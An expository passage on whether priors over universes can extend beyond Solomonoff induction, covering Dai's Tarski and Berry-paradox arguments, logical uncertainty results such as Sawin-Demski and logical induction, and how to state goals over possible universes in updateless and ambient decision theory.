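The Singularity Institute (later MIRI) also treated this as an open problem. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (lukeprog, 2011), its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, asked how to extend Solomonoff's theory to higher-order logics and have it handle observation selection effects, the biases that arise because observers only see universes that contain them. Yudkowsky had in mind a prior that favoured second-order theories with compact axioms. An agent using this prior would ask which models of those theories contain agents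 like itself.

### A device that decides every sentence

Dai saw in 2005 that the repair has the same kind of gap as the original. Suppose the prior uses the language of second-order arithmetic, and the aliens bring a device that correctly labels every sentence of that language "true" or "false". By Tarski's theorem, the language cannot describe this device:

1. If it could, it would contain a formula True(n), meaning "the device labels sentence number n true".
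2. Gödel's method for making sentences refer to their own code numbers would then give a sentence G, with code number g, that is equivalent to "not True(g)".
3. If G is true, the device labels it true, so True(g) holds and G is false. If G is false, the device labels it false, so True(g) fails and G is true. Both cases are contradictory.

A universe that contains the device therefore has no description in the language, and the prior gives it a probability of zero. No evidence can raise this probability, because updating only multiplies it by another number. Dai thinks we should give the aliens' claim a small but positive probability.

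The prior does cover weaker versions of the claim. We can sort sentences by how often they alternate between "for every set" and "there is a set". Second-order arithmetic can define truth for sentences with up to any fixed number of alternations, although the definition gets longer as that number rises. An agent could come to trust the device on sentences with up to ten alternations. But it would have little confidence in the device's answers to sentences with twenty, because the hypothesis that covers them is longer and has much less weight. The agent would have to learn to trust the device again at each new level, whereas a person would probably generalise from the first successes.

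### Would a background set theory help?

In the comments on *Open Problems*, Yudkowsky first suggested that the problem was with the story, not the prior. If the device answers questions about the universe it is in, we can ask it whether it will answer "no" to this very question. No consistent universe contains a device that always answers such questions correctly, so zero is the right probability.

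Dai replied that the device answers questions about a particular logic, not about its own universe, which would take a richer language to describe. This answers Yudkowsky's objection, because a question about the device's own output is not a sentence of the logic.

Yudkowsky then proposed fixing a background theory ST, a second-order set theory with finitely many axioms. The device would label a sentence true if it held in every structure that is a set in the universe that ST describes. Second-order logic can describe this device, so the prior gives it a positive probability.

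Dai tested the proposal with the sentence "ST is false". If no set is big enough to be a model of ST, this sentence is true in every set, and Yudkowsky's device labels it true. But ST is true in the universe of sets as a whole, so the device Dai had in mind labels the sentence false. Yudkowsky objected that some universes of sets contain smaller models of set theory, where his device would also label the sentence false. He concluded that the device's behaviour depends on which model of ST it works in.

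Zermelo's theorem supports Yudkowsky on this point, because the shortest full model of second-order set theory contains no set that is a model of the theory, while every taller full model contains one. But this does not solve the proposal's problem, because whichever model we choose, Yudkowsky's device reports what holds in all the sets inside it, and Dai can still ask about a device that reports what is true in the model as a whole.

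Yudkowsky later stated the problem more generally, saying that a definition of truth covering every language in a collection of formal languages lies outside that collection. He was still trying to work out how an AI should deal with this, and doubted that second-order induction was to blame. Dai agreed that the difficulty was more general, and wanted either a method of induction that gave every such device a positive probability or a principled reason for giving some of them zero.

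### Berry's paradox

Dai's second argument adapts a paradox about the phrase "the smallest whole number that cannot be defined in under twenty words". The phrase has fewer than twenty words, yet it appears to define that number.

In May 2009, Dai applied the idea to priors. Let P be any probability distribution over objects that we can list in order, such as strings. Let x be the first object with

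P(x) < 1/(3↑↑↑3).

The arrows are Donald Knuth's notation for huge numbers. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many 3s. Such an x exists, because no more than 3↑↑↑3 objects can each have a probability of 1/(3↑↑↑3) or more. But if P has a short definition, so does x. A prior that favours objects with short descriptions should therefore give x a far higher probability than P does, so P is not such a prior.

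A commenter objected that this is not a description of x under the universal prior, since no program can use it to compute x. Dai replied that an uncomputable physical process might find x and present it to us, so the prior should allow for that. Another commenter concluded instead that not every short description deserves a high probability.

If the second-order prior's own language could define P, it would also contain a short description of x, and P would have to give x a high probability. This is a contradiction, so the language cannot define its own prior. The prior may still exist, but stating it requires a richer language, in which x has a short description that does not affect its probability under P.

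Demski asked whether the paradox depends on the assumption that only the length of a description matters. Dai answered with a version of the paradox that assumes dominance instead. A prior P dominates another prior Q if there is a positive constant c such that P(x) ≥ c × Q(x) for every x, so P(x) can be smaller than Q(x) by at most a fixed factor.

Given P, we can build a probability distribution P′ that P does not dominate. For each n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, P′ gives probability 1/3ⁿ to the first object x with P(x) < 1/(3↑↑↑n). If the same object comes up for several values of n, we use the smallest. P′ shares the remaining probability among the other objects in proportion to P. For the object chosen at n = 2, P′ is more than 847 billion times as large as P. This ratio grows without limit as n increases, so no constant multiple of P is at least as large as P′ for every object.

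Dai stated the result in terms of the Tarski hierarchy, a series of languages in which each can define truth for the one before. If P is definable at one level, P′ is definable at most one level higher. So no prior definable at a given level dominates every prior definable at the next.

The universal prior avoids this problem within its own class, the priors whose values a program can approximate from below with better and better estimates. It dominates every other prior in that class, and the rival P′ is not a counterexample because it falls outside the class. But among all the priors that a logical language can define, none dominates the rest.

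### Does the universal prior lose anything?

Yudkowsky questioned whether we need a wider prior. He thought Solomonoff aimed to predict the universe at least as well as any computable method, including the reasoning of someone who believes in uncomputable physics, and was not assuming that the universe itself is computable.

The proof uses the logarithmic score, which charges a predictor −log₂ q bits when something happens to which it gave probability q. Giving the actual outcome a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and giving it 1/8 costs three. Suppose a k-bit program computes the predictions of a rival, Q. Then M(x) ≥ 2^(−k) × Q(x) for every string x, and taking logarithms gives

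−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ Q(x) + k.

If a rival predictor takes 1,000 bits to describe, the universal prior's total log loss exceeds the rival's by at most 1,000 bits, even after a trillion observations. The proof assumes nothing about where the data come from. *Solomonoff Induction, by Shane Legg*, a LessWrong post by cousin_it, confirms that the bound holds even in an uncomputable universe that favours the rival.

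The constant can still be large. If the rival is a person, the shortest program that imitates that person's predictions might be billions of bits long, so the guarantee could be too weak to be useful over any realistic period.

### Adversarial sequences and Busy Beaver bets

Dai argued that a good logarithmic score does not guarantee good decisions. Imagine a sequence in which every bit is the opposite of the one that the universal prior considers more likely. No program can generate it, but it exists mathematically. *Does Solomonoff always win?*, also by cousin_it, compares three games played on such sequences:

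- **Stating probabilities:** players get a logarithmic score. No computable player can beat the universal prior by more than a constant.
- **Betting at even odds:** players stake part of their money on each bit and can't go into debt. No computable player can end up with more than a fixed multiple of the universal prior's money.
- **Forced guesses:** players must name the next bit, and win or lose one dollar each time. On this sequence the universal prior is always wrong, so it has lost n dollars after n rounds. "Always guess 0" and "always guess 1" have opposite totals, so at any time at least one of them has not lost money.

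The universal prior does well in the first game because its predictions approach 1/2. It gives each actual bit a probability of at most 1/2, so its log loss is at least one bit per round. A predictor that treats the sequence as coin tosses loses exactly one bit per round. Since the universal prior's total loss can exceed that predictor's by at most a constant, its predictions must get close to 1/2 quickly. When it is forced to guess, it loses a dollar for each of these tiny errors.

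Yudkowsky replied that this environment is a hostile superintelligence, and that good predictions should lead to good decisions in ordinary environments. cousin_it found this convincing but noted that showing hostile environments are rare would require a prior over uncomputable universes. Berry's paradox suggests that no fully general prior of this kind exists.

The forced-guess game still gives no reason to prefer a second-order prior, because for any predictor that doesn't randomise, we can define a sequence that defeats it. One commenter suggested letting the agent randomise. If payoffs are bounded, an agent that chooses randomly among computable strategies, favouring those that have done well, can do about as well on average as the best of them.

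Dai's other examples use the Busy Beaver function. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that a halting machine with n internal states can take from a blank tape. It grows faster than any computable function. Suppose someone believes that the next bit is 0 with probability 1/BB(100), and a correct bet on 0 pays BB(101). The expected payoff is BB(101)/BB(100), so a person can see that the bet is worth more than a sure payment of 1 without being able to compute either number. Dai concluded that a computable agent can use an uncomputable prior, as long as it can prove which act has the higher expected utility. In other cases, the agent would need a way to handle mathematical uncertainty.

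Yudkowsky asked for a more natural example, and Dai offered a sequence of runs of 1s separated by single 0s, where the runs have lengths BB(1), BB(2), BB(4), BB(8) and so on. In each round, a bet on 1 pays 2^(−100) whatever happens, while a bet on 0 pays 1 if the bit is 0 and nothing otherwise. After the first few runs, a person who knows the pattern always bets on 1, because the small payments from a single run add up to far more than 1.

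According to Dai, an agent using the universal prior keeps expecting runs to end at positions with short descriptions, such as twice the length of the previous run. When it assigns a probability above 2^(−100) to the run ending at such a position, it bets on 0 and gets nothing. This happens in every run, so its total loss grows without limit. But fewer than 2^100 positions have descriptions that short, and the agent loses 2^(−100) with each mistake, so it loses less than 1 per run, a vanishing share of what it earns. Dai also described a sequence with much shorter runs, where mistakes would be more common. Its run lengths are the smallest numbers without short descriptions, so it is also designed to defeat the universal prior.

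Yudkowsky is right that no computable predictor has an unlimited advantage in logarithmic score, but as Dai points out, this limit does not apply to every decision problem. The counterexamples rely on hostile data, enormous payoffs or tiny losses repeated forever, so they are weak evidence that a practical agent would perform worse.

A stronger reason to want a wider prior is that the guarantee covers only predictions of the agent's observations. An agent whose utilities depend on whole universes also needs probabilities for facts it will never observe. Two hypotheses can predict the same observations and still differ on whether some distant machine ever halts. In 2009, Demski accepted that a prior with computable approximations could not strictly improve on Solomonoff's predictions, but still wanted one that could explicitly recognise a halting oracle in its environment.

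### Schmidhuber's wider priors

Some priors lie between the universal prior and the second-order one. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) considers machines that run forever and may change what they have already written. Such a machine describes a history if it changes each bit only finitely many times.

These machines can describe the lamp that records which programs halt. One such machine first writes 0 for every moment, then runs all the programs in parallel and changes the nth bit to 1 when the nth program halts. Every bit is eventually correct, although we may never know whether a particular 0 is final.

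Whether this approach yields a dominant prior depends on which changes the machines may make to their output. In one version, a change must move the output later in alphabetical order, as turning a 0 into a 1 does. Schmidhuber used these machines to construct a prior that dominates Solomonoff's and all others in a broad class. With unrestricted changes, there is no such prior. The paper includes a proof by Marcus Hutter that no describable prior dominates all the describable ones. The proof resembles Dai's later argument about the Tarski hierarchy.

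Demski noted that the prior based on unrestricted changes is not computable even in the limit, so no program can approach its values by successive corrections. He suggested partially approximating it with a theorem prover that checks which descriptions converge.

The table shows what each way of describing universes leaves out.

| Hypotheses the prior compares | Halting lamp | Example that still has probability zero |
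|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs (Solomonoff) | Zero | The halting lamp |
| Programs that may revise their output (Schmidhuber) | Positive | A device that decides every sentence of first-order arithmetic |
| Descriptions in second-order arithmetic | Positive | A device that decides every sentence of second-order arithmetic |
| Descriptions in set theory (Dai) | Positive | A device that decides every sentence of set theory |

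Schmidhuber thought the most plausible prior might be one that favours histories a computer can generate quickly, and he did not conclude that we should expect an uncomputable universe. This prior implies that the universe has a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ of lasting 2ⁿ times as long as it has so far, and that apparently random events such as radioactive decay follow a hidden pattern.

### Climbing the orders of logic

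Third-order logic can define second-order truth, so a third-order prior can include the device that defeats the second-order prior. A fourth-order prior can include the device that defeats the third-order one, and so on. One proposal on LessWrong was to continue past the finite orders using ordinals, which extend counting beyond the finite numbers to ω, ω + 1 and so on. The prior would include every order whose ordinal a chosen proof system can prove well-founded, meaning that counting down from it always ends.

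This prior would cover far more universes than second-order logic over the whole numbers. Each ordinal it used would have a finite definition and a finite proof, so the prior could give each of those orders some weight. But every ordinary proof system has a first ordinal beyond all those it can handle. A logic of that order could describe a device that decides every sentence of all the included logics, and the prior would give that device a probability of zero. Someone who trusts the proof system can strengthen it to reach more ordinals, but the stronger system has the same limitation at a higher ordinal. A prior also cannot include every countable ordinal, because there are uncountably many and it can give positive probability to only countably many hypotheses.

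### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Dai still regards the matter as unsettled. *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, Dai's November 2025 list, includes Solomonoff induction among "problems with specific philosophical and alignment ideas". Readers still linked to Dai's 2012 post on the subject in May 2026.

Other recent work mostly keeps the restriction to computable processes. Leon Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, also from November 2025, presents Solomonoff induction as an ideal for predicting sequences that a computable process generated. *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (2025) develops a counterpart of Solomonoff's main theorem in complexity theory, the study of the resources that computations need. This moves towards more practical prediction rather than extending the theory to universes that programs cannot generate.

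A later comment on *Open Problems* gives a practical reason for this choice. Researchers studying Busy Beaver machines have reached about six states and found some machines whose halting depends on notoriously hard problems in mathematics, but the great majority clearly halt or clearly run forever. The commenter expects a powerful enough computable approximation to Solomonoff's method to handle most problems well, with a rare few remaining beyond it. This is plausible for prediction, but it doesn't provide a probability for the hypothesis that an alien box is right about every program.

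## How could a computer hold sensible probabilities for statements it can neither prove nor refute?

A prior over universes written in second-order logic has definite values under full semantics, but no program can calculate them, so an agent would have to work with estimates. Demski described the basic difficulty in a January 2013 essay. After reading Yudkowsky's posts on second-order logic, he thought it was a good candidate for a language of thought, because it seemed able to express every meaningful mathematical statement anyone had come up with. He wanted "every property" to include properties that nobody has defined yet. But he needed to know how strongly it is rational to believe such statements, which for someone who reasons with probabilities means finding a prior over second-order sentences.

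### Drawing theories at random

Demski's earlier method for first-order logic uses a program that draws sentences at random, favouring short ones, and collects them into a theory. It throws out theories that contradict themselves or anything already known. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it belongs to a theory produced this way. A program can't always tell whether a theory is consistent, but it can keep searching for contradictions. By the completeness theorem, every first-order theory without a model contains a contradiction that the search can find, so the program's estimates converge to the right values. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a variant that draws random programs and uses the sentences they print, so that one short program can supply an endless list of axioms.

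The method has a problem with arithmetic. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose this is true, but the first-order axioms of arithmetic don't prove it. Some of the random theories will include the statement that there is an exception. If a theory also includes the statement that the exception is below a million, a calculation refutes it. But a theory that includes only the statement that an exception exists never leads to a contradiction, because it has a model in which the exception is a nonstandard number. Logicians call such a theory omega-inconsistent because it implies that an exception exists but also proves, for each particular number, that it isn't one. As the program checks more numbers, it rules out the more specific theories and the probability of an exception falls, but that probability may level off above zero.

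*An Untrollable Mathematician* presents the same lower bound as an advantage. Its prior also draws sentences at random, and the probability of an undecided sentence is never lower than the chance that it is drawn next. So nobody can push that probability arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 by choosing which proofs to reveal first, and the probabilities converge even for sentences that are never decided. However, this protection also prevents the program from becoming sure of Goldbach's conjecture by checking cases.

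### Checking cases

Demski's first repair was to assign a probability of 1/N to the conjecture being false after N even numbers have passed the test and none has failed. If one ever fails, the probability becomes 1 permanently. If the conjecture is true, the probability that it is false approaches zero as N grows. Demski considered 1/N a very rough rule. The first exception could be enormous, so he thought the probability should shrink more slowly, roughly like the chance that a random program that has already run for a long time will still halt.

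The rule applies to Π₁ statements, which have the form "every number has property P", where a program can check P for each number. It does not apply to Π₂ statements, which have "for every" followed by "there is", such as "for every n, there is a pair of twin primes greater than n". If there were no such pair above some n, a program looking for one would search forever without reporting failure. Where no method can converge on the truth, Demski wanted the probability to stay away from both 0 and 1. He also wanted the probabilities to obey the usual laws, for example that a statement is never more probable than something it implies, and he expected this to be fairly easy to arrange.

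Quantifying over all properties is harder, because under full semantics there are too many to list and check one at a time. Demski pointed out that the problem remains even if we consider only properties that a formula defines. For example, we can define a whole number as anything that has every property that belongs to 0 and always passes from one thing to the next. Being a whole number is one of those properties, so to check the definition property by property, we would already have to know which things are whole numbers.

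He therefore fell back on Henkin semantics, where the random-theory method works again but the doubt about Goldbach's conjecture returns. To remove that doubt, he added a class, NAT, containing 0 and everything reached from 0 by repeatedly taking the next number. The program checks cases in this class, so the probability it assigns to the conjecture holding throughout NAT approaches 1. By the second-order definition, any class that contains 0 and the next number after each of its members contains every whole number. NAT is such a class, so the conjecture is at least as probable for the whole numbers as for NAT.

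Demski found this inelegant and wondered which other classes needed the same treatment. The treatment works for the whole numbers because the designer has told the program which cases to check. No similar rule exists for the real line, because no list of names covers all its points.

### Gaifman's condition

The logician Haim Gaifman had stated the principle behind case checking in 1964. For any property F,

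P(every n has F) = lim P(F(0) ∧ F(1) ∧ … ∧ F(n)),

where the limit is taken as n grows. In English, the belief that all numbers have F should equal the limit of the belief that the first n of them do.

Suppose the general claim that every number has F starts with a probability of 0.2, and the probability that the first n numbers all have F falls towards 0.2 as n increases. When it has fallen to 0.25, an agent that has checked those n numbers and found that they all have F should believe the general claim with probability 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. With further checking, this approaches 1. If the probability for the first n numbers instead falls only as far as 0.3, the agent's belief levels off at 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67, however many numbers it checks. The remaining 0.1 of the 0.3 belongs to models in which every ordinary number has F but some nonstandard number does not.

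No program can approximate beliefs that are coherent (they obey the laws of probability), include certainty about simple facts such as 2 + 2 = 4, and satisfy Gaifman's condition for all of arithmetic.

1. A statement without quantifiers is a calculation, so it has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.
2. Suppose "every n has F" is true and each instance has probability 1. Then any finite number of instances together have probability 1, and by Gaifman's condition so does the general statement. If the general statement is false, some instance has probability 0, so the general statement does too.
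3. "There is an n with F" is the negation of "every n lacks F", so we can repeat step 2 for any number of quantifiers.

Every truth of arithmetic therefore has probability 1 and every falsehood has probability 0. If a program's estimates converged to these values, we could use the program to define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which contradicts Tarski's theorem.

### Sawin and Demski's theorem

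Demski's plan required less than this, because a program's probabilities had to converge to 1 only for true Π₁ statements. But at MIRI's workshop in July 2013, he and Will Sawin proved that if the probabilities do this and also satisfy some plausible coherence conditions, they converge to arbitrarily low values for some short Π₂ statements that are true. MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced the written version of their result.

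We can see how this happens with a self-referential sentence. Let D be the sentence "for every m, there is a stage after m at which the program gives D a probability below 1%". Gödel's method for self-reference lets us write D in arithmetic.

Suppose D is false. Then after some stage m, the program always gives D a probability of at least 1%. This statement is Π₁, because we can check each later stage by running the program. Since it is also true, the program's probability for it converges to 1. But the statement implies that D is false, so a coherent program's probability for D converges to 0, which contradicts the assumption that it stays at or above 1%. D is therefore true, and its probability keeps dropping below 1%. If the probability converges, its limit is at most 1%. Replacing 1% with 1/m gives a true sentence whose probability converges to 0.

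As Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain in *Logical Induction* (2016), it follows that no program can approximate a method of assigning probabilities that is coherent in even a weak sense, always learns true Π₁ statements from examples, and never becomes certain of anything without proof. In January, Demski had hoped for all three properties. A designer has to give up one of them, but the sentence D is contrived, and the theorem doesn't imply that a program would be wrong about twin primes.

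### A prior for higher-order logic

*Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* keeps Gaifman's condition but gives up computability. Its language is Alonzo Church's simple theory of types, a higher-order logic with variables for individuals, functions of individuals, functions of those functions, and so on. A property is a function from individuals to truth values. The paper uses Henkin semantics, and its proofs rely on compactness.

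Besides Gaifman's condition, the paper proposes that a prior shouldn't rule out possibilities in advance, since no evidence can raise a probability of zero. The strongest version of this requirement, which the paper names after the mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, gives a positive probability to every sentence that has a model. This conflicts with Gaifman's condition. Suppose the language has a name for only one object, a. The sentence "a is red, but something is not red" has models, so Cournot's requirement gives it a positive probability. But "a is red" is the only instance of "everything is red" that the language can express, so Gaifman's condition gives "a is red" and "everything is red" the same probability, which means the first sentence must have probability zero.

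The paper therefore requires a positive probability only for sentences with a separating model. In such a model, any two different functions that the language can define differ for some object that the language can name. A prior can confirm every universal hypothesis that has a separating model if and only if it meets both this weaker requirement and Gaifman's condition.

To prove that such a prior exists, we can list all the sentences that have a separating model, choose one such model for each, and give the ith chosen model a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)). The weights are then 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, which add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the chosen models in which it is true.

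This prior allows learning from examples. A simpler prior might treat the colour of each raven as an independent coin toss. After a million black ravens, it would still give the next one a probability of 1/2 of being black, and if there are infinitely many ravens, it would give probability 0 to all of them being black. The prior in the paper gives "all ravens are black" a positive probability from the start, so this probability approaches 1 as we observe more black ravens.

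The paper also considers a model that adds a chain of nonstandard numbers to the whole numbers, with a property B that fails at just one nonstandard number. A prior that puts all its weight on this model gives probability 1 to B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on, but probability 0 to "every number has B". No observation could correct this prior. The paper's own prior excludes the model because the one number without B has no name, so the model isn't separating.

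That protection depends on the vocabulary. If the language has an operator meaning "the one thing such that", then "the number that lacks B" names the exception. That makes the model separating, so Gaifman's condition no longer excludes it. The paper leaves the operator out of its logic, which loses little because we can rephrase sentences that use it.

No program can construct the prior, because no program can determine which sentences have separating models. The paper outlines how an agent could use the prior to assess hypotheses and choose actions, but calls this agent fictitious and leaves approximating the prior as an open problem. According to Garrabrant and colleagues, Sawin and Demski's theorem implies that no program's estimates can converge to this prior.

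### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues instead keep computability and coherence and give up Gaifman's condition. Their program assigns probabilities to sentences and revises them each day, while a separate process slowly publishes theorems. The probabilities are prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the program must buy or sell shares at its current prices.

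A trader is a strategy for buying and selling based on the prices so far. It must produce each day's orders in polynomial time, meaning its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. We value its holdings under every assignment of truth values that is logically compatible with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if, over all days and all these assignments, its possible losses stay within a fixed limit but its possible gains do not. The logical induction criterion is that no trader exploits the market.

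A permanent price of 50 cents for "1 + 1 = 2" would violate the criterion. A trader that bought one share a day would make 50 cents a day once the theorem was proved, and would risk only what it had spent before then.

It also constrains the prices of sentences that the theory never decides. Suppose a theory proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. If A costs 20 cents and B costs 30 cents, a trader can buy ten shares of each for $5. Once "A or B" is proved, at least one set of ten shares must be worth $10, so the trader has gained at least $5, even though nobody will ever learn which set it was. Repeating the trade would exploit the market.

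The program that satisfies the criterion simulates more and more traders and looks for prices at which they can't profit. Traders' orders have to vary continuously with the prices, so if they would buy at one price and sell at another, they do neither at some price in between. This also lets the program handle sentences about itself. For the series of sentences "on day n, my price is below 80 cents", the price on day n approaches 80 cents.

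Many other guarantees follow from the criterion:

- Every price converges. If a price kept swinging between two levels, a trader could profit without limit by buying low and selling high.
- The limiting prices are coherent. Theorems approach a price of $1, and sentences that the theory refutes approach zero.
- The program can learn patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a slow computation always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but the theory can't prove this in general. The program learns to expect one of these outputs for the nth input by day n, even if running the computation would take far longer.
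- If there is no efficient way to predict certain distant digits of π, the program learns to give each of them a 10% chance of being 7.
- The price of an undecided sentence does not converge to 0 or 1. If it fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on. It would spend at most $1 in total, but its shares could be worth any amount.

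These guarantees concern the long run, so the program would still satisfy the criterion if we replaced all the prices on day 23 with zeros. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical, and it has no method for deciding which questions are worth thinking about.

### What the market does about nonstandard times

The program works with any theory whose axioms a computer can list, including Peano arithmetic, set theory and the standard axioms of second-order logic. But the traders' profits depend only on what the theory proves, so the market can't rule out a model in which every theorem is true.

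Consider again the machine that searches Peano arithmetic for a contradiction, and suppose the market is based on Peano arithmetic. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the market's probability on day n that the machine halts within f(n) steps approaches zero as n increases. The probability that the machine ever halts converges to a positive number, because Peano arithmetic can't prove that it never halts. The remaining doubt corresponds to models of Peano arithmetic in which the machine halts at a nonstandard time.

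If we condition the market on the false statement that the machine halts, the resulting prices satisfy the criterion for Peano arithmetic with that statement as an extra axiom. In the limit, these prices give the statement probability 1. But for any computable f, they eventually give a low probability to the machine halting within f(n) steps.

This can affect decisions. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if the machine never halts and 0 otherwise, and the probability it assigns to the machine halting converges to 0.05. It values the machine's universe at 0.95 and would choose a guaranteed 0.97 instead, although the universe is actually worth 1. Thinking for longer does not correct the error. Conditioning the market on the consistency of Peano arithmetic does, but the same problem then arises for a machine that searches the strengthened theory for a contradiction.

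Logical induction avoids the mistake described by Sawin and Demski's theorem. It never becomes certain of a Π₁ statement that its theory can't prove, so it isn't forced to disbelieve sentences like D.

### Second-order statements under full semantics

We can run a logical inductor on the usual axioms and rules of second-order logic. Everything provable from them is true under full semantics, so a proof never leads the program to converge on a falsehood. But nothing guarantees that its probabilities will favor the truth for sentences the axioms and rules don't decide.

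The continuum hypothesis can be stated as a claim about sets of real numbers. Under full semantics, the second-order theory of the real line makes it either true or false, but the usual axioms of set theory, ZFC, don't decide which if they are consistent. The program's probability for the hypothesis therefore converges to a number strictly between 0 and 1, and nothing in the criterion makes that number closer to the correct answer. Its probability for the negation converges to 1 minus that number, so an agent can use both in an expected-utility calculation without contradicting itself. But another program that satisfies the criterion could converge to different numbers.

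A more capable program could do better on particular sentences, but not on all of them. By Tarski's theorem, no program's answers converge to the truth for every sentence of first-order arithmetic, and second-order arithmetic includes all those sentences.

An uncomputable prior like the one in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* doesn't carry over directly either, because full semantics lacks compactness. In the earlier example theory, c is a whole number but is not 0, not 1, not 2 and so on. Someone can be certain of each of its axioms without breaking any law of probability that concerns finitely many sentences. But the theory has no model under full semantics, so these beliefs don't correspond to any probability distribution over universes.

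Gaifman's condition would rule out these beliefs about c, because under it, certainty that c differs from each number implies certainty that c differs from all of them. The condition is less useful for the real line, because it directly constrains only beliefs about instances that can be named, and most real numbers have no name in any countable language.

An agent can still change its mind about the continuum hypothesis by accepting new axioms. A logical inductor gives a positive probability to any list of axioms that a computer can generate, provided the list is consistent with the inductor's theory, so we can condition it on any such list. The list may imply either the continuum hypothesis or its negation, and the logical induction criterion does not favour the true axioms.

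## How would a goal be stated over possible universes, and what goes wrong?

An agent with sensible probabilities for undecided statements still needs a utility function, and its designer has to write it in some language. The proposals here all start from the theory Dai sketched in 2009, later called updateless decision theory.

### Preferences over the histories of programs

Dai's theory attaches value to execution histories, the complete records of what programs do. *Towards a New Decision Theory* includes a puzzle called counterfactual mugging as an example. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If the coin lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts the agent would have paid after heads.

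Dai writes the puzzle as a short program that starts the agent with $100 and calls its decision procedure. An agent that pays ends with $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050. An agent that refuses ends with $100 either way. If utility equals the final balance, Dai's agent pays, even when it already knows that the coin landed heads. The theory is called updateless because the agent's output affects the program's history in both cases, and the agent keeps giving weight to both after it learns the result.

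*Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) gives a more formal version. For each program, the designer lists the histories that the program might produce, as far as the algorithm or its writers know. A program with no inputs has only one actual history, so most of the listed histories are impossible. The agent ranks the histories because it doesn't know which one is real.

In a later comment, Dai wrote that an ordering on the histories of all possible computations could represent any conceivable preference, except preferences about uncomputable universes. For example, it could not represent a desire for a lamp that records which programs halt.

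Vladimir Nesov objected that histories of the universe are a poor basis for values, because we will never be certain of the true laws of physics. Dai replied that an agent that cares about all programs is uncertain only about which programs it is in, not about the laws of the whole collection. This answers Nesov if every possible universe is a program, but not if some universes are uncomputable.

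The 2009 post recommends preferences over all mathematical structures as the default, because we can't rule out that all of these structures exist physically, and because we may care about some of them whether or not they do. The agent would try to improve only the parts of mathematics that depend logically on its decisions and that it can reason about. Dai listed two problems that would need fully general solutions: how to handle uncertainty in any area of mathematics, and how to translate vague human preferences into exact preferences over structures.

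### Ambient decision theory

Dai did not specify how the agent's "mathematical intuition", the component that estimates how programs will run, would work. *Ambient Decision Theory* describes a variant that uses first-order logic instead. Nesov (2010) introduced this variant in *Controlling Constant Programs* with Newcomb's problem, in which an agent may take one or both of two boxes. One box always holds $1,000. A predictor puts $1,000,000 in the other, closed box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves the box empty.

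Nesov treats the whole situation as a program that takes no input and contains the agent's own code. The program's output is already determined, but the agent doesn't know it. The agent looks for proofs of statements such as "if I take one box, the program outputs 1,000,000" and "if I take both, it outputs 1,000". Nesov calls these statements "moral arguments". When its time runs out, the agent takes the action with the best outcome it has proved.

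One of the two statements is about an action that the agent will not take, so the universe it describes is inconsistent. This causes trouble if the agent proves in advance what it will do. If it proves that it will take both boxes, for example, it can also prove that taking one box yields a billion dollars, because a false assumption implies anything. This would lead it to take one box after all. As a safeguard, Nesov suggests that the agent immediately take any action it proves it will not take. A consistent agent with true beliefs about its own program will then never find such a proof.

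Nesov's sequel, *Notion of Preference in Ambient Control*, replaces the program with axioms. The agent reasons in a first-order theory, such as Peano arithmetic or ZFC, with added symbols A for its actual action and U for its actual utility. Its preference is the set of axioms that define U. These axioms can refer to structures that no program generates, so they can express the preferences that Dai's program histories left out.

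However, first-order axioms usually have many models, and U can have a different value in each. The symbol A has the same value in every model, because the agent's program stops after a finite number of steps and even a weak theory of arithmetic can prove what it outputs.

A goal over possible universes can therefore fail in three ways:

- The language may be unable to state the goal.
- The statement may also be true in universes that the designer didn't intend.
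- The statement may be correct, but the agent may be unable to work out whether a universe satisfies it.

These failures need different remedies, and fixing one can make another worse. For example, a more expressive language can state more goals, but it also contains more statements that the agent can't prove or refute.

### "The button is pressed at some time"

Suppose a universe has endless discrete time and one button. A designer wants the button to be pressed at least once and doesn't care when. The obvious first-order statement of this goal is

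∃t Pressed(t),

with utility 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false.

Take any first-order theory of time that is true in ordinary endless time, whatever the button does. Add the goal, together with an infinite list of sentences:

¬Pressed(0), ¬Pressed(s(0)), ¬Pressed(s(s(0))), …

Any finite part of this enlarged theory has a model in which the button is pressed later, so by compactness the whole theory has a model. In that model, the button is pressed at a nonstandard time, so the goal is true and the utility is 1 even though the button is unpressed at every finite time.

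The same problem can arise without the infinite list. Suppose a machine searches the agent's own first-order theory for a contradiction and presses the button if it finds one. If the theory is consistent and includes arithmetic, it allows a press at a nonstandard time, as with the earlier machines of this kind. The agent may therefore overvalue the machine as a way of getting the button pressed.

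The second-order version of the goal requires the press to come after finitely many steps:

∃t [ Pressed(t) ∧ ∀X ( ( X(0) ∧ ∀x (X(x) → X(s(x))) ) → X(t) ) ].

The part beginning with ∀X applies the earlier definition of reachability to the moment t. This is what the designer meant under full semantics, but under Henkin semantics the press could again come at a nonstandard time.

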